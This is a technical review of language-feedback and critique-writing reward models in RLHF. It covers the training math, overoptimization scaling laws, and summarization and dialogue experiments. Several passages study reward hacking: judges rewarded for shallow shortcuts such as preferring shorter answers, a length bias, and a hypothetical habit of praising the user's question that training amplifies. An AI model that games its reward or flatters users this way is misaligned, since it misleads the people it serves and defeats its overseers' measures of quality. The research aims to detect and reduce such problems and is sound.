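# Do language-feedback reward models improve reinforcement learning? The evidence from summarization, dialogue, mathematics, coding and creative writing

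## How language feedback enters a reward model, and how a reward model trains a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A training run produces far more answers than people can read, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Its scores then replace human judgments during training. The usual reward model outputs only a number. Others learn from written critiques, or write a critique or a chain of reasoning before they score. These usually predict preferences better, but experiments have had mixed results on whether a language model trained on their scores also writes better answers.

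### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The standard pipeline comes from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, described in full in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The fine-tuned model was the starting point for the policy, which is the language model in training, seen as a rule for producing answers to prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The team turned each ranking into pairs of a better and a worse answer, and trained a reward model on the pairs to score answers. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that its answers scored higher.

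In an invented example, a labeler compares two answers to the prompt "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" Answer A is "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to circle the Earth, so the same half always points at us." Answer B is "The Moon does not rotate, so the side that faces us never changes, which is why nobody had seen the far side before the space age." B reads well but is wrong, and the labeler picks A.

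A scalar reward model takes the prompt and one answer and outputs a number r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training minimizes −log P for the answer the labeler picked. If the labeler picked A, and the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2, the formula puts the chance that A wins at 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the chance would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the loss.

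The label in this scheme is a single bit. It records that A won, but not that B is wrong about the Moon's rotation. A model trained on thousands of such pairs may learn that true statements win, or that short answers win. People agree only moderately on these choices. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group 69.6% of the time.

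The policy then maximizes the average, over its own answers y to prompts x, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) )

where π is the policy and π_start the model from which it set out. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, in units called nats. If the policy gives an answer 2.7 times the probability that the starting model gave it, the log ratio is 1 and the policy pays a penalty of β. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a policy that moves far enough can collect high scores for bad answers.

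### Where the critique comes in

A critique can enter this pipeline as an input to the reward model, as something the reward model writes before it judges, or as a target on which the reward model trains. For the Moon question, with invented scores, the models would look like this:

| Reward model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Prompt and one answer | 1.2 for A, 0.2 for B |
| Scalar, with a critique as input | Prompt, one answer, and a critique of it from another source | 2.1 for A, −0.8 for B |
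| Verdict-only | Prompt and both answers | "A" |
| Critique-writing | Prompt and both answers | "B claims that the Moon does not rotate, which is false. A gives the real reason. Verdict: A" |
| Critique-writing, trained on human critiques | Prompt and both answers | The same kind of text, but training also checked its content against a critique that a person wrote |

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) tests the input route by adding critiques written by other language models to the preference data. For reward models built on LLaMA-7B, accuracy on the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, rose from 54.5% without critiques to 75.0% with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, but fell to 43.1% with critiques by the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat. So a reward model of this type depends heavily on the model that writes its critiques. During policy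 training, that model also has to critique every new answer.

A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgment as text. The verdict-only version outputs "A" or "B" immediately, while the critique-writing version reasons first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) formalizes the second version as sampling a reasoning text z from the prompt and the two answers, then sampling the verdict from the prompt, the answers and z. Both versions can also work pointwise, grading one answer by itself instead of choosing between two. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a project on models that handle images and text, used a hybrid in which one output layer wrote a critique and another produced a number from the prompt, the answer and the critique.

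Most critique-writing models train under outcome supervision, which rewards the model when its final verdict matches the label, whatever the critique contains. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that guessing rarely solves a mathematics problem, which has many possible answers, but is right half the time when the model chooses between two answers. On the Moon question, "A is shorter. Verdict: A" would earn full reward, and training would reinforce the habit of preferring the shorter answer.

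The proposed remedy is critique supervision, but human critiques are expensive, and Li and colleagues had them for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs. They used these critiques to train a helper model to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. The reward model then received a bonus for covering those points correctly, but only when its verdict was also right.

With each of these routes, the text of the critique, such as the statement that the Moon rotates, reaches the reward model but not the policy. The usual training algorithms pass the policy only a number or a choice between two answers, so a critique can help the policy only by making that number or choice better.

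### Turning scores into better answers

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy as it is. It samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

y* = the answer among y₁, …, y_N with the largest r(x, y)

Picking the highest-scoring of N answers still shifts the distribution of answers away from the starting model's, by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000.

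Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, changes the policy's weights. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it computes the ratio ρ between the probability under the new policy and the probability under the policy that produced the answer, and it maximizes the average of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

Here Â is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the answer turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a separate value model, which has to be trained alongside the policy and takes up memory. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to move the policy far in one step.

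Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it: the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and each answer's advantage is its score relative to the group,

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Four answers with scores 2, 4, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. These advantages go into the same clipped formula that PPO uses. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard version puts the KL term in the loss and often samples far more answers per prompt than PPO does. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt.

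Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so the advantages depend on how the reward model orders the policy's answers to the same prompt and on the relative gaps between their scores. If all the scores tie, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Researchers also use GRPO to train reward models that write critiques. Li and colleagues had to handle ties in that setting, because the rewards were all zero when every sampled verdict on a pair was wrong.

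Online DPO (direct preference optimization) suits a reward model that compares answers and gives no score. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes the version of Guo and colleagues, in which the current policy writes two answers and a language model picks the better one, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. The policy then takes a step to reduce

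−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) and π_ref is a frozen reference model. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with β times the policy's log ratio in the place of the score. Since the policy writes fresh pairs throughout training, the judge keeps facing answers unlike those it learned from.

### Overoptimization and the reference judge

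Checking whether rising scores mean better answers requires a separate measure of the answers' quality, and asking people at every step of training is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead. Their standard of quality was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimized policies against a small model and scored the results with the gold model. From here on, this report calls the small model the training judge and the gold model the reference judge.

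The training judge's score kept climbing. The reference judge's score climbed, flattened and fell, and the stage at which it falls while the other still rises is overoptimization. One of their samples makes the process concrete. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, by a training judge of 12 million parameters, was "A sponge", which the reference judge scored at 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a much higher score from the training judge and −0.34 from the reference judge. (With 30,000 answers the winner was a pothole, at 0.55. Single questions are noisy, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many of them.)

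Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the reference score R follows

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-N selection

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning with PPO

with a and b fitted to each setup. Roughly, a is the early rate of gain and b the strength of the decline. The best-of-N formula came from data up to N = 1,000 and then correctly predicted an experiment with N up to 60,000. The other formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold right at the start.

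As an invented example for best-of-N, let a = 1 and b = 0.25. The reference score peaks where the slope of the curve, a − 2bd, is zero. This occurs at d = a/(2b) = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. The score there is a²/(4b) = 1. (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) At d = 3, with about 22,000 answers per prompt, the reference score falls to 0.75.

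For reinforcement learning, let a = 1 and b = 0.4. The slope of the score is a − b log d − b, which is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1), or about 4.5. At this peak, the KL divergence is 20 nats and the score is b times d, or 1.8. By d = 8, the score has dropped to 1.35. If a better training judge lowers b to 0.36, the peak moves to d = 5.9 and its score rises to 2.1. Gao and colleagues saw this pattern under reinforcement learning when they enlarged the training judge: a stayed about constant and b shrank. The two methods should not be compared at equal d, however, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same progress.

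In their runs, the KL penalty helped little. The reference score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty acted like early stopping, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Other work suggests that how much penalty a run needs depends on the quality of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that training with 70-billion-parameter reward models benefited from a lower KL penalty coefficient (β), while training with smaller ones did not.

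The same rise and fall occurs with methods other than PPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter judge as the reference and found that the peak grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons the training judge learned from. More labels therefore help only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M from 2.5 to 3.6. They selected and reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy, and for their smallest judges log M fits about as well. Either way, returns diminish steeply, which is a reason to seek more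 information from each comparison, for example through a written critique.

The 2022 design has become the usual test bed. Raychev and colleagues (2026) and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, both use a version of it to compare judges that write critiques with judges that give only a verdict. Gao and colleagues acknowledge one built-in limit, which is that the reference judge is itself a model, so a policy that it scores highly may still fail to please people.

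### What would count as an improvement

A policy trained on a critique-writing reward model may be better than a matched policy trained on a scalar or verdict-only one, meaning that its answers score higher with the reference judge, with human raters or on a test suite at the point where training would stop. Overoptimization may be delayed or milder, so that the reference score peaks later or falls less steeply afterwards. Or there may be no lasting gain, because the two policies end up level or an early lead disappears.

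A peak can come later without being higher. With a = 0.84 and b = 0.3, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = 6 instead of 4.5, but its height is still about 1.8. The later peak would be useful anyway, because ordinary training has no reference curve to show when to stop, and stopping late loses less reward when the top of the curve is flat.

Static accuracy, the share of fixed answer pairs on which a reward model agrees with the labels, cannot distinguish these three outcomes. It is measured on answers collected beforehand, while the outcomes concern what happens as the policy moves away from those answers. It also gives every pair equal weight, which optimization does not. If a reward model ranks 99 of 100 answers to a prompt perfectly but puts the worst one on top, it gets 4,851 of the 4,950 possible pairs right, an accuracy of 98%. Best-of-100 selection among these answers picks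 the worst one every time, while best-of-2 picks it in one draw out of fifty, although the model's accuracy is 98% in both cases. The damage therefore depends on how hard one optimizes.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust under best-of-N selection, regardless of their size and amount of training data. But these were all scalar models from one family, trained the same way on labels from one source. A model that writes critiques and one that gives only verdicts can differ in training method as well as output. When they do, equal accuracy is much weaker evidence that they will fail on the same answers.

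## Summarization: the first tests of written feedback

Several early experiments with written feedback trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The TL;DR dataset pairs these posts with short summaries, and OpenAI had already released 92,000 human comparisons of summaries for such posts. A person can compare two summaries in about a minute, so it was practical to have people judge the finished policies. The experiments used the written feedback at different stages of training, and none compared a policy trained with a critique-writing reward model to one trained with a scalar reward model.

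### Critiques turned into training examples

For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues hired annotators to evaluate and write summaries of 5,000 posts. FeedME, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, wrote three summaries of each post. The annotator picked the better of two, wrote a critique of the third that named its most important shortcoming, and wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. Most critiques (77%) concerned missing information, and 16% concerned factual accuracy. In a smaller sample, a comparison took 62 seconds on average, a critique 183 and an ideal summary 196, so one critique took about as long as three comparisons.

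FeedME then used the critique to write five refinements of the third summary. For example, if a summary of a post about a broken lease left out that the tenant had already paid a deposit, the critique would mention the deposit and a good refinement would add it. To choose among the five, the team asked FeedME, in five different wordings, whether each one was a proper improvement, and kept the one with the highest average probability of a favourable answer. They then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to produce the chosen refinement from the post alone, using supervised learning and no reinforcement learning.

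The selection step was weak. People preferred the chosen refinement to one picked at random from the five 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest refinement to a random one 65% of the time. Some of the gains below may therefore come from length.

For comparison, Scheurer and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter OPT reward model on the annotators' 5,000 comparisons. This pointwise, verdict-only model was given no critiques and answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a summary was excellent. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was 73.4%, against 71.8% for the same model trained to output a scalar, a difference within the margin of error. They used the probability of "Yes" to select the best of 64 summaries.

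Human evaluators then ranked the summaries for 698 test posts. The table shows how often they preferred each method's summary to the one written by an annotator, in two separate evaluations. Standard errors were 1.6 to 1.9 points.

| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME, one sample | 22.5% | not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's original summaries | 27.3% | not included |
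| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned to write a critique and then a refinement | not included | 26.1% |
| FeedME, best of 64 | highest | 45.1% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements, best of 64 | not included | 50.8% |

Refinements and human summaries worked about equally well as training material, which is surprising because people rated the human summaries themselves more highly. The reward model did better than either, using feedback that took annotators a third of the time, but it needs more computation later because every answer requires 64 samples. The method in the last row matched the human references, and Scheurer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that critiques and comparisons provide complementary information.

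That inference needs a control they did not run, best-of-64 selection from the model fine-tuned on human summaries. Without selection, that model scored 35.4%, about the same as the 36.0% for the model fine-tuned on refinements. The same reward model might have improved it just as much, in which case the critiques added nothing beyond what ordinary demonstrations would have.

The evidence that the critiques mattered comes from an earlier step. When FeedME rewrote its summaries without a critique, people preferred the rewrite to the original 59.4% of the time. This rose to 63.9% with a critique, and to 69.1% when the rewrite was also selected from five candidates. So most of the improvement came from making a second attempt, and a smaller part from the critique. Crowd workers judged that the rewrite fixed the main problem named in the critique in 49.6% of cases when FeedME was given the critique,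 and in 30.8% when it was not.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), claimed roughly human-level summaries from only 100 critiques. In the 2023 experiment, a model trained on 100 critiques did worse than FeedME. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the difference came from the critiques, which the researchers wrote themselves for the 2022 paper and which often spelled out what the summary should contain. The 2023 comparison was also harder because it used new human-written summaries, which people preferred to the Reddit summaries 72% of the time.

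Because annotators are slow, other researchers had models write the critiques. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) studied this on summaries that answer a question about a passage, using over 6,000 questions on 2,000 passages. The critiques were meant to help people find flaws and were not used to train a policy. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) did use reinforcement learning, but to train the model that wrote the critiques, so that a fixed GPT-3 would revise its outputs better.

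### Reasoning behind the preference labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model could replace the people who compare summaries. Their labeler, the large version of Google's PaLM 2, read a post and two summaries, and they used its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" as the label. In a second version, the labeler wrote an explanation of about 60 tokens before they took the probabilities. They ran each pair in both orders because the model tended to favour whichever summary came first.

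With a short instruction, reasoning raised the labeler's agreement with human choices from 76.1% to 77.5%. With a long instruction that defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, it raised agreement from 77.4% to 78.0%. Both gains are small, and the standard error of each figure is about 0.7 points on a test set of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. Averaging over 16 explanations, sampled with some randomness, lowered agreement to between 72.8% and 76.2%.

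The explanations influenced only the labels. These labels, such as 0.6 for one summary and 0.4 for the other, were used to train a scalar reward model built on PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller version. The reward model then scored summaries from a policy of the same size, without generating any reasoning, and the policy was trained on those scores with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO.

Human raters preferred the policy trained on model-written labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and a policy trained on human labels 73% of the time. The two policies were even when compared directly. Both wrote longer summaries than the starting model, about 160 characters against 132, and statistically correcting for length lowers their preference rates over the starting model to 59% and 61%. This is good evidence that model-written labels can replace human ones for this task, but it does not isolate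 the effect of reasoning.

Lee and colleagues ran a smaller test that comes closer. They trained one policy on labels from the short instruction without reasoning, and another on labels from the long instruction with reasoning. Raters preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after the length correction. But the two sets of labels differ in both instruction and reasoning. Together the changes raised the labeler's agreement by 1.9 points, while the long instruction alone raised it by 1.3 and reasoning alone by 1.4, so either could be responsible for the better policy.

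In this test, the preferred policy was trained with the less accurate reward model, which agreed with people on 74.2% of held-out pairs, compared with 77.9% for the other. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on fixed pairs may not reflect how useful a reward model is in training. If reasoning did improve the policy, it did so without making the reward model more accurate on such pairs.

They also tried dropping the scalar model. In this direct version, PaLM 2 XS graded each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward was the average grade weighted by its probabilities:

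s = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10)

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 6 and 8 thus gives a 7. The prompt asked for the grade at once, so this is again a verdict-only model. For comparison, the team used PaLM 2 XS to label pairs, trained a scalar reward model on those labels, and trained a second policy on its scores. Raters preferred the policy with direct grades 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction.

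The generative reward model beat the scalar one on summaries, but reasoning cannot explain why, because the labels used to train the scalar model were produced with reasoning and the direct grades were not. Lee and colleagues suggest that the scalar model lost information when it learned from the labels, and that it became less accurate as the policy's summaries grew less like those it was trained on. Another possible cause is position bias, which can affect a judge that compares two summaries but not one that grades a single summary. When the team swapped the two summaries in a pair, PaLM 2 XS chose the summary in the same position 56% of the time, and its labels matched human preferences on only 62.7% of pairs.

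### Rewards for individual words

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, used critiques during reinforcement learning itself. PPO normally receives one score at the end of a summary, so it needs many samples to learn which words affected that score. Cao and colleagues added GPT-3.5 as a critic and gave it the post, the summary and the reward model's score. It listed the shortest passages that contained a flaw, each with a label such as "Irrelevant" or "Factually Incorrect". In an example from the critic's prompt, someone asks why people changed universities, and the critic marks the words "and decided to change" as irrelevant.

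The reward at token t is then

r(t) = α₁ · r_score(t) + α₂ · r_critic(t)

Here r_score is the reward model's score, which is zero except at the last token, and r_critic is nonzero only on the tokens the critic marked. The weights were 1 for the score and 0.1 for the critic, though an appendix table gives the critic's weight as 0.2.

In an invented example, the reward model gives a summary a score of 3, and the critic marks tokens 10 to 13, each of which adds −0.1 to the reward. The return at a token is the sum of all rewards from that token to the end. Ignoring the KL penalty, the return without the critic is 3 at every token. With the critic, it is 2.6 for the first ten tokens, rises by 0.1 after each marked token, and is back at 3 from token 14. The policy can therefore learn where the problem was. The critic's error labels don't affect the reward, so a factual error lowers the return as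 much as an irrelevant remark of the same length.

The policy was GPT-2 large, a small model even then, and it trained on 30,000 posts. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and had learned from OpenAI's comparisons. Its average score on test posts was 2.34 for the starting model, 3.25 for the policy trained with ordinary PPO, and 3.88 for the policy trained with the critic. The policy trained with the critic also needed fewer samples to reach a given score. Cao and colleagues found the same advantage when the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 served as both policy and critic.

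However, these scores come from the judge used in training, so they would also rise under overoptimization. A human evaluation on 200 test posts provides stronger evidence. Five raters, who agreed with one another reasonably well, judged the policy trained with the critic best on coverage, coherence and factual accuracy, with a clear lead on accuracy. The higher scores therefore reflected better summaries, at least at the end of this run.

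It is less clear that the location of the flaws made the difference. GPT-3.5 is much more capable than the other models in this setup, and its marks also reflect its own standard for a good summary. In an additional experiment, Cao and colleagues replaced the reward model's score with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with a human reference. The critic did not make ROUGE-1 rise noticeably faster, but it did make the preference model's score rise considerably faster, even though that score was not part of the reward. This suggests that the critic moved the policy toward GPT-3.5's standard, beyond what the reward measured.

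The paper does not include a run in which GPT-3.5 added a single overall grade to the final score, which would have separated the effect of its opinion from the effect of where it placed its marks. In a placebo test, the same proportion of tokens received the critic's rewards at random. This did not help, so the placement of the marks mattered. But that test used a different task, making a model's text less toxic, as did the test that showed an advantage for the critic with the same amount of computation.

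### The missing comparison

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained the same summarizer once with a critique-writing reward model and once with a scalar one, although one may exist. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) trains summarizers with GRPO, but its rewards are based on length and on matching the source's topics, not on critiques. *SHE* (2025) compares a generative and a scalar reward model, but for judging the relevance of search results in online shopping. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, was 77.04 for the baseline, 77.31 with the scalar model and 77.66 with the generative one. The difference is small, and the task, unlike summarization, has a correct answer.

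It remains open whether a judge that first writes down what a summary left out or got wrong gives better rewards than a scalar model trained on the same comparisons. A fair test would start both models from the same base model and include a generative judge that gives only a verdict, to separate the effect of the critique from the effect of using a generative model. It would also need a fixed rule for turning verdicts into rewards. According to *RRC* (2026), the usual method is to have the judge compare each answer with a reference answer and use the probability that it picks the new answer as the reward.

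Such a test would also have to follow the policies over time. Scheurer and colleagues always selected from 64 samples, Lee and colleagues had people rate one chosen checkpoint of each policy, and Cao and colleagues tracked progress only with automatic scores. So these experiments cannot show whether written feedback delays overoptimization or makes it milder.

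## Dialogue and instruction following: from selecting answers to training on the scores

Researchers working on general chat assistants, unlike those working on summarization, have compared critique-writing reward models with scalar ones trained on the same pairs. They mostly did this by having each model select the best of several answers, without training a policy. A later experiment with the reward model CE-RM-4B trained policies, but it compared critique-writing models only with one another.

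### A reward model that critiques before it scores

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) presents a reward model with the hybrid design described earlier, in which one output layer generates the critique and another produces the score. The model scores each response separately on a continuous scale, so it can learn from preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss, like a scalar model.

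Its training has three steps:

1. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a far larger model, writes a critique of every answer in the preference data, and the reward model learns to imitate these critiques.
2. The reward model writes its own critique of every answer, and these replace the large model's critiques in the data.
3. The layer that produces the number, which is new at this point, learns to score answers with the self-written critiques in view.

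The loss in the third step is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺, ĉ⁺) − r(x, y⁻, ĉ⁻) ) + λ · L_critique

where ĉ⁺ and ĉ⁻ are the model's own critiques of the better and the worse answer. L_critique is the usual next-word loss on those critiques, which keeps the model able to write them, and λ sets its weight.

The second step replaces the large model's critiques with the small model's worse ones because the large model is absent when the reward model is in use. Take the earlier wrong answer that the Moon does not rotate. The large model's critique would almost always name the error, so a scoring layer trained on such critiques would learn to rely on them completely. In use, the small model might write only that the answer is clear and well organized, and the scoring layer would then give the wrong answer a high score. If the scoring layer trains on the small model's critiques instead, it can learn how far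 to rely on them.

The control was a scalar model trained from the same base model on the same pairs. Ankner and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Llama-3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each kind. To make the pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt, and the 405-billion-parameter model picked the better one.

Ankner and colleagues tested static accuracy on RewardBench and best-of-N selection on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding prompts modelled on real requests. For each prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote up to 16 answers and the reward model selected one. The 405-billion-parameter model then judged whether the selected answer beat one by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table gives the differences from the scalar model in percentage points. The rows for models trained without the second step are calculated by subtracting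 the losses they report for omitting it.

| Critique-writing model | RewardBench accuracy | Best-of-16 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, scoring layer trained on its own critiques | +4.65 | +1.84 |
| 8B, scoring layer trained on the large model's critiques | −0.95 | −1.47 |
| 70B, scoring layer trained on its own critiques | +5.84 | +0.89 |
| 70B, scoring layer trained on the large model's critiques | +2.81 | −0.67 |

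With all three steps, critiques improved both accuracy and win rate, and the win rate was equal or better at every N from 2 to 16. But win rate improved much less than accuracy. The 70B model gained more accuracy than the 8B model but only about half as much in win rate. The model in the last row was nearly three points more accurate than its scalar control, yet its win rate was 0.67 points lower. That difference is small, and the win rates varied so much with the sampled answers that Ankner and colleagues averaged over four sets of them.

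The critique-writing model has an advantage in this design because the same 405-billion-parameter model labelled the pairs, wrote the critiques and judged the final answers. For each pair, the scalar model received one bit from that judge, while the critique-writing model also received two paragraphs. Part of the gain in win rate may therefore come from learning more about this judge's preferences, and would not necessarily appear with human judges. The accuracy gain is less exposed to this problem because RewardBench has its own labels.

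### Why selection is a weaker test than training

Ankner and colleagues use best-of-N as a proxy for the quality of the policy that a reward model could produce through training. The proxy takes little compute and avoids the training algorithm's settings, which can spoil a run for reasons unrelated to the reward model. But it also leaves out most of the optimization pressure that training puts on a reward model.

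Selecting the best of 16 answers shifts the distribution of answers by only about 1.8 nats, as computed earlier. The policy that generated these answers also generated those in the reward model's training pairs, so the reward model never had to score unfamiliar text from a policy that had changed.

Selection also cannot make a rare bad habit more common, as training can. Suppose a reward model gives too high a score to answers that open by praising the user's question, and the policy does this once in 1,000 answers. A set of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing one, so best-of-16 would almost never reveal the reward model's error. A training run that samples eight answers to each of 50,000 prompts produces 400,000 answers, and about 400 of them would open with praise even if the habit stayed equally rare. But each high score would make the policy more likely to praise the question again,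 so the habit would spread.

Best-of-N uses only the top-ranked answer, while GRPO uses the scores of the whole group, including the gaps between mediocre answers. A reward model that reliably ranks the best answer first but orders the rest at random would work well for best-of-N but make GRPO training noisy.

### Other results without a trained policy

The experiments described earlier, which gave the reward model critiques as input on mathematics and reasoning questions, measured only the reward model's accuracy. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* assumes that better accuracy leads to better policies, and acknowledges that its reward models were never used to optimize one. Its chat results also show that a reward model can become more accurate and still be unsuitable for training a chat assistant. With 5,000 training pairs, the reward model built on LLaMA-7B was right on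 only 20.1% of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised this to 24.5%. Critiques by the weak LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which lowered accuracy on reasoning, raised it to 56.7%, probably because they weakened the model's preference for the wrong answers.

Critiques helped least when the starting model was strong or training pairs were plentiful, and developers who train chat assistants at scale usually have both. Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model that had already learned from many preference pairs, scored 90.3% on reasoning without critiques and 87.1% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo, though critiques raised its score on a set of deliberately tricky chat pairs from 73.9% to 82.5%. The benefit of critiques from Command R+, a larger model in the same family, shrank as the number of training pairs grew and had almost vanished at 200,000. The paper's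 estimate that a good critique is worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs therefore applies to small datasets.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, found larger gains with a strong starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their method, Critic-RM, uses no larger teacher model. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a grade from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues keep a pair of answers only if the better answer has the higher average grade. The same model then either ranks the critiques, so that the best two can be kept, or merges them into summaries. The reward model learns to write critiques in its first pass through the data. During the second pass, the weight on critique writing falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 while the weight on scoring rises. Critique writing comes first because it improves with repetition, whereas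 reward models tend to overfit if they train on their labels more than once.

Yu and colleagues retrained the competing methods on the same pairs and the same base model, which makes their table unusually informative:

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scalar | 86.4% |
| Scalar, with critiques as input | 87.3% |
| Critique-out-Loud | 87.6% |
| Critic-RM, merged critiques | 89.6% |
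| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 90.5% |

The gain from Critique-out-Loud was 1.2 points here, compared with 5.84 in the experiment by Ankner and colleagues with a model of the same size. Their experiment started from a base model, while this one started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so the smaller gain fits the pattern found with Command R. Filtering the critiques seems to have recovered some of the lost benefit.

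The abstract of the Critic-RM paper reports an improvement of 3.7% to 7.3%, but this range combines two comparisons. The 3.7% is the relative gain over the scalar model, or 3.2 points. The 7.3% is a gain over Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which Yu and colleagues prompted as a judge but did not train on the pairs. More than half of the gain over the scalar model comes from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to about 94%. Accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly, from 98.3% to 98.0% or 97.5%. At least as RewardBench measures it, this leaves little room for Critic-RM to produce a better chat assistant on such prompts.

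Yu and colleagues also used their reward models only to select answers. Llama-3.1-Instruct models with 8 and 70 billion parameters answered questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, and each reward model chose the best of 16 answers. Both versions of Critic-RM chose better answers than the scalar model did. This agrees with the result of Ankner and colleagues, and the test has the same limits as theirs.

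DeepSeek-GRM departs further from the scalar design. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), it writes principles for judging an answer before it scores, and handles several scoring formats and kinds of task. In its published results, DeepSeek-GRM scored 86.0% on RewardBench, against 82.0% for a Critique-out-Loud model of the same size (27 billion parameters) trained on the same amount of data. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark built from questions with checkable answers to imitate best-of-N selection, it scored lower, at 59.8% against 62.4%. Neither benchmark tests a policy trained with these reward models.

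### Pairwise judges and their use in training

Many reasoning judges from 2025 compare two answers. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 using only outcome supervision. The model reasons about a pair of answers and receives +1 if it picks the right one and −1 if it does not, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning that led to correct picks. *RM-R1* (2025) has the judge first write a rubric for a chat question, or its own solution to a reasoning problem. In its experiments on RewardBench, reinforcement learning alone only slightly improved accuracy on hard chat and reasoning pairs, and the best judges had imitated high-quality reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

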